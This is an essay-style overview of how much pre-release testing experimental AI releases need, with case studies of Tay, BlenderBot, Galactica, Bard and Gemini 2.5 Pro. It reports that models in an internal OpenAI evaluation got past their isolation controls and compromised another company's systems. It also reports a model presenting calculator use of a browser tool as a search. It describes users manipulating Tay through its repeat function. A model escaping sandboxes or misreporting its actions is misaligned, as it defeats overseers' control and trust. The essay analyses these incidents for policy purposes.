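# Testing standards for AI systems released to the public as experiments

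## What an experimental release is and how AI systems are tested

An experimental release makes an AI system publicly available online under a label such as "experiment", "research preview", "beta" or "demo". Companies, universities and individual programmers often release systems this way. Developers usually run some checks, called pre-deployment testing, before people outside the organisation can use a system or be affected by it. People disagree about how much testing an experimental release needs, and in particular about whether it may get less than a commercial product.

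### Microsoft's Tay

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter (now X) on 23 March 2016, is still a standard example of an experimental release. Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search team built it to chat like an American teenager. According to eWeek, its purpose was to research "conversational understanding". Microsoft trained Tay on anonymised public data and material from a writing staff that included improvisational comedians, and intended it to pick up language from the people who talked to it. On launch day, Fortune (2016) described such bots as research projects that might never become products worth selling.

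Before releasing its chatbot Tay, Microsoft implemented a lot of filtering, ran extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions, according to the company's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The stated aim of the stress tests was to make talking with Tay a positive experience, which sounds more like a check on how the bot treats friendly users than on what hostile ones could do with it. Microsoft had already succeeded with XiaoIce, a chatbot used by some 40 million people in China, and wanted to know whether a similar bot would captivate people in a very different culture. But XiaoIce operated on a heavily censored internet, so its good record was weak evidence of how Tay would do on Twitter.

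Microsoft expected to learn more, and its chatbot Tay to improve, as more people talked to Tay. The company chose Twitter as the "logical place" to find "a massive group of users".

According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), within hours of Tay's release someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to its account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Many used Tay's "repeat after me" function, which made it post whatever they dictated. Tay then began producing some abusive language without dictation. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". Within 16 hours Tay had sent more than 95,000 tweets, or about a hundred a minute, and Microsoft took it offline.

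A Microsoft spokesperson called Tay "as much a social and cultural experiment, as it is technical" and blamed a coordinated effort by some users, according to AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016). A day later, Microsoft apologized, admitted a "critical oversight" and took full responsibility for not having foreseen the attack. It also defended its method, arguing that no developer can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes and that doing AI well means working "with many people and often in public forums".

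The coordinated attack probably doesn't fully explain Tay's offensive replies. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) describes one that its reporter received after doing little more than tease the bot about pop singers. Some simple precautions were also missing. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reports that Microsoft had apparently set no automatic filter on racist labels and common expletives. This seems to conflict with the "lot of filtering" in Microsoft's account, but they could both be true, since Tay did give canned answers on a few sensitive subjects. Ingram also cites Azeem Azhar, an AI expert, who thought Microsoft could have blocked a list of terms, narrowed the range of replies, or had people moderate Tay by hand for the first few days. Blocking a list of terms would have taken little work. At a hundred tweets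 a minute, moderation by hand would have required a much smaller and slower Tay, which would have made it a different experiment.

The experimental purpose might have justified less testing, but the public setting might have demanded more. Microsoft learned something from the public release that its user studies had not shown. But many of the offensive tweets came from a command that made the bot repeat anything, and a few hostile testers would probably have found that weakness in an afternoon. The experiment was worth running because it had a large audience, which also meant that it failed in public.

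### What the labels mean

No agreed technical standard defines "experiment", "research preview", "beta" or "demo". Each company sets its own definitions, some define the same term in more than one way, and the definitions change.

Google's labels for early releases have changed over time, and its rules for using them differ between products. Google Cloud (2014), the part of the company that rents out computing services, dropped "trusted tester", "limited preview" and "preview" as confusing and adopted "alpha", for a select group of customers, and "beta", for everyone. In *And then there were two* (2020), Google Cloud went back to "preview". It now intends its previews for "test environments only" unless it states otherwise. For programmers who build on its Gemini models, however, Google says a preview model "may be used for production", meaning in a finished service with real customers, and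 warns against this only for experimental models. In March 2025, Google had offered those experimental models as a kind of preview and ruled out production use.

Other companies use these terms just as inconsistently. On a support page for business customers, Microsoft first treats "preview" and "experimental" as synonyms and then lists them as separate types of release. Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features*, a help page for users of its Claude models, places a research preview earlier in development than a beta. Anthropic's *Features overview* for programmers defines beta features as "preview features", makes "research preview" a qualifier that a beta may carry, and adds that a feature may skip stages. OpenAI's *Service terms* classify anything the company offers as an alpha, preview, early access or beta as a "Beta Service", which comes "as-is" and without warranties.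 "Demo" is an even looser term that is rarely defined and usually means a web page where a laboratory or an individual programmer lets visitors try something.

These definitions cover reliability, technical support, and whether a feature will still exist in six months. Customers can learn from them that a preview may break or disappear, but the definitions don't specify which tests for harm a system must pass to receive each label. A company may test its previews as thoroughly as its finished products, but the word "preview" isn't evidence either way.

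A release with a modest label can still become large. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to collect feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. *One of the Most Powerful AIs Ever Created Makes its Public Debut* (Nextgov, 2022) reported that it had over a million users within days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to have learned from this by May 2025, when he promised another "low-key research preview" with a better name this time "in case it takes off", in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Such releases can also carry high stakes. In November 2026, Anthropic began rolling out a beta that lets paying subscribers in the United States link their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude.

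### Public release, closed trial and internal use

A release is public when anyone can use the system, even if they must first sign up or pay. In a closed trial, the developer chooses the participants and can hold them to conditions. For example, OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) let safety researchers apply to try unreleased models, but only for safety research and without sharing their access. OpenAI also classed this access as a "Beta Service", so the same legal category covers both trials for a handful of vetted researchers and features open to every subscriber.

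In late 2022, developers made different decisions about releasing similar chatbots. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. Google was rolling out its LaMDA chatbot in a test environment, and its sister company DeepMind had decided for security reasons not to release its own chatbot, Sparrow, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

Internal use means that only the developer's staff work with the system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different protections for each phase. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. When staff begin to use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. Once outsiders have access, OpenAI is also concerned about misuse and misalignment "at scale".

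Testing a system internally reduces the risk to outsiders but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cybersecurity evaluation in which models got past the controls isolating them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. On 30 March 2016, a week after launching the chatbot Tay and five days after apologizing for its tweets, Microsoft accidentally put it back on Twitter while testing it. Tay sent a stream of repetitive tweets into the feeds of more than 200,000 followers before Microsoft took it offline again.

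### The usual steps before a release

Large developers take roughly the same steps before releasing a system to the public. Smaller developers take some of these steps, and the order varies.

Automated benchmarks tend to come early in testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that software can run and score automatically. It might measure how often a model states falsehoods or complies with dangerous requests. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, so a developer can compare each new version with the last one, but they only cover problems that someone anticipated.

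In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm, so that the developer can find and fix the remaining faults. Tay's "repeat after me" function is the kind of weakness they look for.

Some developers also bring in outside evaluators, who have less reason to want a good result. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside evaluators. They assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangement gives them a secure workplace on OpenAI's premises and sets rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

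Trials with small groups, such as Microsoft's user studies for Tay or invitation-only alphas, show how ordinary people use a system, which is often not how its designers expected. In a staged release, the developer extends access to larger and larger groups and decides at each step whether to continue. Microsoft widened Tay's audience once it "got comfortable" with the early results, but it went directly from small groups to Twitter.

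After testing, the developer decides whether to release the system, and the results can also lead it to delay release, limit access, or add protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concluded from the company's evaluations that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own risk framework. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's rules, that finding did not bar release but did require stronger safeguards.

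The last step is usually to publish a model card or system card, which describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what risks the developer found. Tay was released before this practice began. In ChatGPT's launch post, OpenAI gave some of the same information, warning that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers and would sometimes follow harmful instructions, and that the filter for unsafe content would miss some cases.

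That post also shows how testing can move from before a release to after it. Before the launch, OpenAI had trained the model on human ratings of its answers, and it said lessons from its earlier systems had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful outputs. It then relied on the public for part of the search for unknown problems. It asked users to report harmful outputs, especially ones that came up in ordinary use, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. OpenAI described the launch as a step in its "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing systems early and improving them based on public use.

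### How releases differ

Since the "experimental" label reveals so little about a release, other features have to be considered. The most obvious is the number of users. Tay had over 50,000 followers by the time MIT Technology Review wrote about it, and ChatGPT passed a million users in its first days. The number of users matters because even a low harm rate, the share of uses in which a system produces a given harmful result, can mean many harmful results when a system is widely used. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, a university demo that hosts 2,000 conversations will most likely never have such a case, whereas a service with ten million conversations a day should expect about a hundred daily.

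The harm a system can do also depends on what actions it can take. Tay could post words and captions, and a bad reply caused offence. The agents that OpenAI calls "dots" can buy things and share content on a user's behalf, and a bad action by an agent with a payment card can empty an account. OpenAI makes the user responsible for what its agents do.

A system's exposure depends on how many people it reaches, how often it is in use, and what it can do to them. A bot with a few hundred users and access to their bank accounts may therefore have more exposure than a popular one that writes poems. There is no agreed formula for weighing these factors.

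Withdrawing an experimental release may not fully reverse it. Microsoft could switch off its Tay chatbot and delete the tweets, but AFP noted that many survived as screenshots. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, have even less control because they cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

Finally, it matters who bears the harm. Users have chosen to try the system and may have read a warning. Third parties are people the system affects who neither use it nor agreed to take part. Ingram reported that Tay called the game developer Zoë Quinn a "whore" in a public tweet. Anyone on Twitter could see the insult, even if Quinn had never written to the bot. Quinn said that designers in 2016 who were not asking "how could this be used to hurt someone" had failed.

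Most views on how much testing a public experiment needs fall into four groups. Some people favour lighter testing, arguing that research releases reveal faults no laboratory would find and that heavy requirements would prevent many of these releases. Others want one standard for every public release, because a harmful output does the same damage under any label. A third group argues that developers who experiment on the public owe people more protection than sellers of finished products do, because those people have become subjects of the experiment. A fourth group would base the amount of testing on how many people use a system, whatever its label, with light checks for a demo that a few hundred people try and heavy ones for a preview that millions use.

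## The case for lighter testing of research releases

People who defend lighter testing of experimental releases usually think a developer should test for the harms it can foresee, then release the system and find the rest through public use, even if it doesn't yet meet the standard of a finished product. They give several reasons, which apply to different releases, and some would justify lighter testing for a university demo but not for a chatbot from Google.

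### Faults that appear only in public use

The most common argument for lighter testing is that no laboratory can imagine everything people will do with a system. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), which announced a public chatbot, says that researchers "can't possibly predict or simulate every conversational scenario in research settings alone". OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) similarly says of misuse that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Microsoft's user studies for its chatbot Tay, for example, missed a weakness that message board users found within hours of its release.

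OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports how much of this a developer can find out in advance. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, deletes the older model's reply, has the new model write a replacement, and counts the bad replies. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur in public use, and it made similar estimates for earlier releases after the fact. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means an estimate of 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The method would also have caught the one new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI identified in the chats it studied, in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search.

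A developer with a large stock of old conversations can use them to find many faults that would otherwise first appear in public use, but a group releasing the first system of its kind has no such stock. Public collections are a partial substitute. OpenAI's average error was a factor of 2.44 when it used 100,000 conversations from one of these, WildChat, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data.

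OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on red-teaming for those cases. A public release is likely to reveal faults this rare only if it is large. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of messages, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a fault that occurs once in 200,000 messages, a demo that handles 2,000 messages has about a 1% chance of producing it. A demo would have to handle about 600,000 messages for a 95% chance, and someone would still have to notice the fault and report it. This is a problem for the argument for lighter testing, because the small demos that seem safest to release with light testing reveal very little about rare faults, while a release large enough to reveal them exposes many people to the system.

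### OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI has made the fullest case for learning from public use. In its 2023 statement, it said that it released new systems "cautiously and gradually" to a steadily broadening group of people, with substantial safeguards, and improved them as it learned. It had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. It offered its most capable models only through its own services, where it could watch for misuse and act on it. It also argued that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that people can't adjust without encountering it. Its account of gradual release fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT, which OpenAI had opened to everyone at once four months earlier.

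OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, adds a reason to learn from early releases. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or beats people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive as a sudden leap. On that view, developers should practise by treating each system with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI says is why it at first held back its text generator GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

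Early systems can do less, and fewer people depend on them, so mistakes with them should do little harm. The argument also depends on each step being small and on lessons from one system applying to the next. OpenAI was cautious about how well lessons carry over, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history and argued that its post favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The history matters because OpenAI had published GPT-2 in stages during 2019, smallest version first, which looks more like an early case of iterative deployment than the opposite of it. Brundage's other point concerns the burden of proof. A gap in testing is a reason to wait if the developer has to show that a system is safe, but a reason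 to go ahead if critics have to show that it is dangerous. The post does say that some future models may be too risky for general release, in which case OpenAI might limit them to trusted users or release only tools that the AI had developed.

In its 2026 statements, OpenAI treats that exception as the normal case for its strongest models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) uses "iterative deployment" to mean limited, monitored use inside the company. A model built to work alone for long periods failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. The reasoning is the same as in 2023 ("No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior"), but employees are now the first users, and OpenAI wants stronger safeguards before it widens access. This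 also weakens the claim that only the public can reveal unexpected faults, since a few hundred employees doing real work can sometimes reveal them too.

A month later, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company decided to expand testing before any release and to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that even internal testing becomes riskier as models improve. The company had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers be required to produce structured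 safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, long before any decision about release. In late November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

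OpenAI still believes in learning from use, but it has changed its view of how much can go wrong in the process. The premise that early systems are weak no longer holds for a frontier model, even one that nobody outside the company has used. It still holds for a small model from a university lab, at least for dangerous capabilities. But a weak model can still cause harm, because although it is less useful to a hacker, it is more likely to give its users bad advice.

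### BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

Meta put BlenderBot 3, a large chatbot that could search the internet, online on 5 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT. Most earlier chatbot research had used paid annotators in controlled settings, and Meta wanted longer and more varied conversations with people who had their own reasons to talk. Meta AI described the demo as "also part of the research" and promised to share conversations and updated models so that other groups could build on them.

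BlenderBot 3 had more substantial safeguards than Tay. Meta admitted only adults in the United States, who had to acknowledge that the bot was for research and entertainment and could make untrue or offensive statements. They also had to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. Filters checked for unsafe replies, and the bot tried to change the subject when a sensitive topic came up. According to the technical report *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta planned to retrain the model in large batches and did not update it live, so hostile users could not quickly change its behavior. The team was also developing ways to filter out or discount feedback from users who seemed to be acting in bad faith. Meta had run safety and bias tests beforehand and published the results, but it called the live demo the "most stringent safety test".

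The bot still embarrassed Meta within days. Information Age reported that the bot had claimed Donald Trump was still president and had repeated antisemitic stereotypes. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies "painful" to see but said such demos were necessary for building robust systems.

Meta published two sets of figures on how often users complained. In the launch post, it said that users had flagged 0.16% of responses as rude or inappropriate, and that 1.1% of users had flagged responses as incorrect or nonsensical, 1.2% as off-topic, 0.12% as "spammy" and 0.46% for other reasons. By Pineau's update of 8 August, Meta had collected 70,000 conversations, and a quarter of participants had given feedback on 260,000 messages. They had flagged 0.11% of these as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. The drop from 0.16% to 0.11%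 probably doesn't mean that the bot had improved in three days, since Meta wasn't retraining it live.

Users flagged 0.11% of the 260,000 messages as offensive, or about 290, and flagged nonsense about twelve times as often. These figures are far milder than the headlines suggested, but they include only what users chose to report. Someone who coaxed an antisemitic remark out of the bot to post a screenshot had no reason to flag it, and people who saw the screenshot had no way to flag it.

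The demo did produce research. Meta's ParlAI page for the data, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, offers more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback from people who agreed to share them. The 2023 paper of the same title found that people preferred a model trained on this material to the original, and that it gave safer replies in difficult conversations. This is good evidence that a public demo can lead to a safer system, but weaker evidence for testing less beforehand, because Meta could have spent another two weeks on red-teaming and still collected the same conversations afterwards. To justify lighter testing, one also has to show that the extra testing would have cost too much or come too late.

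Meta's next well-known demo, Galactica, went worse. It was a language model trained on scientific papers and textbooks, and Meta offered it as a tool for summarising research and drafting scientific text. The company opened the demo to the public in November 2022 and withdrew it after three days, once users had shown that it wrote fluent but false science and made up references. Critics, including Michael Black of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, thought its errors were dangerous because they sounded authoritative. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended the demo and blamed its withdrawal on people who had casually misused it.

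LeCun had a point, because many of the worst examples came from people trying to get them, and a tool for drafting text can be useful without being reliable. Still, the case for withdrawal seems stronger for Galactica than it would have been for BlenderBot, even though Galactica was less insulting. People chatting with BlenderBot could laugh off a silly answer, but people went to Galactica for science, and an invented reference in a draft can reach readers who never saw the demo or its warnings.

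The dispute also bears on the argument that openness lets outsiders find faults. Outsiders found serious faults in Galactica in just three days. After Meta closed the demo, most people could no longer look for more, but researchers could still obtain the model and study it. Meta had handled the largest version of BlenderBot 3 similarly, letting anyone in the United States chat with it but giving the model itself only to approved researchers. Outside scrutiny therefore doesn't always require a public launch, but when developers approve access, they choose who examines the model.

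### Warnings and Google's Bard

Users who know that a system is experimental can trust it less and check anything important. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and professor emeritus at New York University, is quoted in ABC17 News' *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive* giving similar advice about BlenderBot: "don't take these things seriously". If all users took that advice, an unreliable chatbot would do them little harm, but whether they take it depends on whether they understand the label.

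Google relied on the label "experiment" when it released its chatbot Bard in March 2023. The main account of that decision is a Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which drew on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. ChatGPT's success had alarmed Google, and in December 2022 senior leaders declared a "code red". According to the employees, these leaders decided that the public might forgive new products' shortcomings as long as Google called the products "experiments".

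That same month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles. She suggested that faster releases might require some compromises. Google scored its products' readiness for release in several categories, and some, such as child safety, still required a score of 100%. For "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said a product might not need 99% and "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough for a launch.

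Google also asked its employees to try Bard before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that pilots who followed its landing instructions would often crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. In March, people familiar with the matter said, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team, who had concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Google opened Bard to the public as an "experiment" shortly afterwards.

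Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. She said they approved a "limited experimental launch" with continued training, stronger guardrails and appropriate disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees thought it had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) also argued that it was unfair to single Google out, since rival chatbots made things up too, and that "companies need a period of experimental public testing to polish their products".

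Much of Bloomberg's account comes from unnamed employees who were unhappy with the company's direction, so their claims about what leaders were thinking deserve some caution. But Gennai's reply does not contradict the central facts that reviewers had raised risks and Google launched anyway. She disputes who made the decision and how carefully they made it.

Bard is a poor example of learning from the public because Google's own staff had already found the dangerous answers about flying and diving in ordinary internal testing. Once a developer knows about a fault, it can't justify releasing the system by the need to discover faults. It needs another reason, such as having fixed the fault or judged it tolerable. Gennai's guardrails may have been such a fix, and a launch with them could have been defensible. The disclaimers were weaker protection, because a general warning that a chatbot makes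 mistakes doesn't tell a novice diver which statement is wrong, and the people most likely to ask are the least able to check. If the employees are right about the leaders' motives, the label was also meant to protect Google's reputation, which it could do without making anyone safer.

### The cost to universities and small groups

Google could afford to test Bard for longer, but a university department may not be able to pay for anything like a company's testing, and might stop releasing systems if the law required it. Wernick and Meding (2025), both of the University of Tübingen, make this argument about the European Union's AI Act in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*. Machine learning researchers normally publish their code and models alongside their papers, on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and major conferences encourage them to. Wernick and Meding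 argue that the Act can treat this as supplying a product, even when it is free, and that its research exceptions don't clearly cover publication.

Researchers could then have the same duties as Meta, Google or Anthropic, without "the time, budget and expertise" to meet them. For a system in one of the Act's high-risk areas, such as hiring or education, they would have to keep planning how to manage its risks for as long as it existed, document their design choices and data, and prepare for technical failures. These duties would continue after publication, when the grant may have run out and the doctoral student who wrote the code may have left. Breaking the high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million. Wernick and Meding fear that researchers will publish less as a result, and everyone will learn less about how to make AI trustworthy.

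Lawyers could dispute this reading on the grounds that EU law protects the freedom of science and that academic publishing isn't a commercial activity, though Wernick and Meding consider both objections and reject them. Even if they are right about the law, they don't estimate what compliance would cost or give an example of a project that researchers abandoned because of it. The heaviest duties also wouldn't apply to most small demos, such as a chatbot that writes limericks, because these aren't high-risk systems.

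Much of the burden they describe is documentation and upkeep, not testing. Basic testing can take few resources. A few colleagues can spend an afternoon trying to make a chatbot misbehave, and a lab with some computing power can run its model on public conversations like those in WildChat. Large developers do far more. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of training and evaluation takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. A university can't match that, and for a small demo it probably doesn't need to. Limited resources are therefore a good reason to spare small groups the paperwork and permanent monitoring, but a poor reason to skip basic testing.

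Wernick and Meding would keep the Act, but they want the EU to confirm that researchers are free to publish and to give public research institutions the same support and consideration as small companies. To protect consumers, they suggest labelling research releases "pre-compliant research publications", with a safeguard to stop commercial developers from using the same route to avoid their duties. The safeguard would be needed often, since companies with far more money than any university also call their launches experiments.

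Until the law is clearer, they advise researchers to publish only the model, not a complete system such as a web demo, and to state that the model is for research only. That may well reduce the legal risk, but it could increase the risk to the public, since a lab can switch off a demo, as Meta did with Galactica, but can't recall a downloaded model.

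## The case for one standard whatever the label

People who want one standard for every public release argue that how much damage a system does depends on what it can do and whom it reaches, and that its label changes neither. Bard's advice on scuba diving would have been just as dangerous if Bard had been released as a finished product.

Supporters of a single standard also argue that developers choose their own labels, and that nobody outside the company checks whether a release is really an experiment. If experimental releases can skip tests that take time and money, a company in a hurry has a reason to call its release experimental. A team could also use the label sincerely and skip the same tests, since most AI systems are unfinished in some sense.

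An "experiment" label can reduce harm if it works as a warning, as defenders of lighter testing hope. A developer that relies on the label can check whether it works by watching a few dozen people use the system. If the label makes them careful, the developer can count that as a test result under the same standard as everyone else.

### Testing and publishing

Calls for one standard often conflate the claim that developers must test experimental systems as much as finished ones with the claim that they must publish the results just as soon. A company could test a model thoroughly and publish nothing for months, or report very little testing in a model card published on the day of release.

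The argument for testing is that a bad answer hurts people from the first day of a release. The argument for publishing is that outsiders need information about a system while they are exposed to it. Publishing is also easier, because writing up finished tests takes much less work than running them, although a company may have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker.

In a March 2025 piece on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weekly AI newsletter Transformer argued that when companies regulate themselves, transparency is the only way to enforce good practice. Without a report, nobody outside the company can tell whether it ran any tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro has become the main test case for this dispute.

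### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called it "state-of-the-art" on many benchmarks and reported that it had debuted in first place on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Only developers and paying subscribers had access at first, but on 29 March Google opened the model to all users of its Gemini app, saying in a post that it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap" (Android Authority, 2025). According to TIME, that included hundreds of millions of free users. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, called this "a rather widespread release" for a model marked experimental.

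Google published no model card with the release. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model beforehand and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them, and publishes a card when a model is ready for production. She also said that Google had already run safety tests. TIME later summarised her explanation. A limited release is hard to reconcile with the rollout to free users five days before she spoke.

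Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the release, by which time it was calling the model a "preview". In this first version of the card, Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities, "coming soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page document "meager". He suggested in Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or that it might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until the full release. Google told the same reporters that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

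Google added detailed results on 28 April, more than a month after the release. The version of the card Google published on 9 May describes automated safety tests, red-teaming by specialists and by software, and evaluations by staff outside the development team. Google also tested for dangerous capabilities in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, AI research, and deceiving the people who oversee the model. The model reached none of the levels Google considers critical, but it crossed a lower "alert threshold" for helping hackers, so Google planned more frequent tests and faster work on protections.

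The card only partly supports Google's statement that it had tested the model before release. Google wrote that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, "gave us confidence" that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google sets its alert thresholds well below the critical levels, so if one model stays under a threshold, Google can assume that models developed before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating every test, but it doesn't show whether Google had tested 2.5 itself for dangerous capabilities by 25 March. Bankston's first explanation could therefore be right about those tests even if Google had followed its own rules.

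When Google replaced the experimental version with a new preview on 6 May, it ran the automated safety tests again and also checked child safety. For dangerous capabilities, it repeated only some of the hacking tests and otherwise relied on its results for the experimental version. The preview therefore got fewer tests for dangerous capabilities despite its more finished label, which made sense because the two versions were so similar. The "experimental" label seems to have delayed publication here, but there is little evidence that it reduced testing.

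People were using the experimental version during the six weeks it lasted, which weakens any argument from Google that documenting every short-lived version is a waste of effort. Some models also never get past the experimental stage. Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, notes in a footnote to its *Model cards* page that it released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only", and the page lists no card for it. The policy Doshi described did not require one, though Google may not have chosen the label for that reason.

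### The White House and Seoul commitments

Google had made public promises about testing and reporting, and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was largely about whether those promises covered an experimental release.

In July 2023, Google and other companies agreed to the first set, the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). These apply to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of such models, and a report on every "significant" public release. Each report would cover the safety evaluations, the model's limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The introduction says companies should make sure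 their products are safe before introducing them to the public. The commitments don't exempt experiments, but they set no deadline for the reports.

GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted that the commitments also lack principles for deciding whether to release a model. A company could run every test it had promised, get worrying results, and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

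Google and 15 other organisations agreed to the second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires them to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not deploy the model if they can't keep the risk below those thresholds. They also promised to be open about how they do this, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risk.

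The Seoul text defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. It doesn't define "deployment", so a company could argue that releasing a model as an experiment doesn't count as deploying it. But it would be strange to say that a model open to hundreds of millions of people hasn't been deployed. The company would also still have a duty to be transparent, which doesn't depend on deployment.

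Both sets of commitments therefore seem to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google said led the field and which anyone could use. It is less clear whether Google broke them. Nothing Google published shows that it failed to assess the model's risks before release. Google did owe the public a report, but neither text sets a deadline, so a delay of a few weeks went against the purpose of the commitments more clearly than against their wording. A general policy of publishing no report until a model reaches production would be worse, because a frontier model that stayed experimental would never get the report that the White House text requires.

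Google's silence about outside testers is harder to defend. In April 2025, Google didn't answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, or its American counterpart had evaluated the model. The card mentioned external testers but didn't name them.

### The letter from British lawmakers

On 29 August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. About 60 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures signed it. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. It argues that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" does not release Google from its obligations, and that a frontier system has been deployed once "anyone on the internet" can use it.

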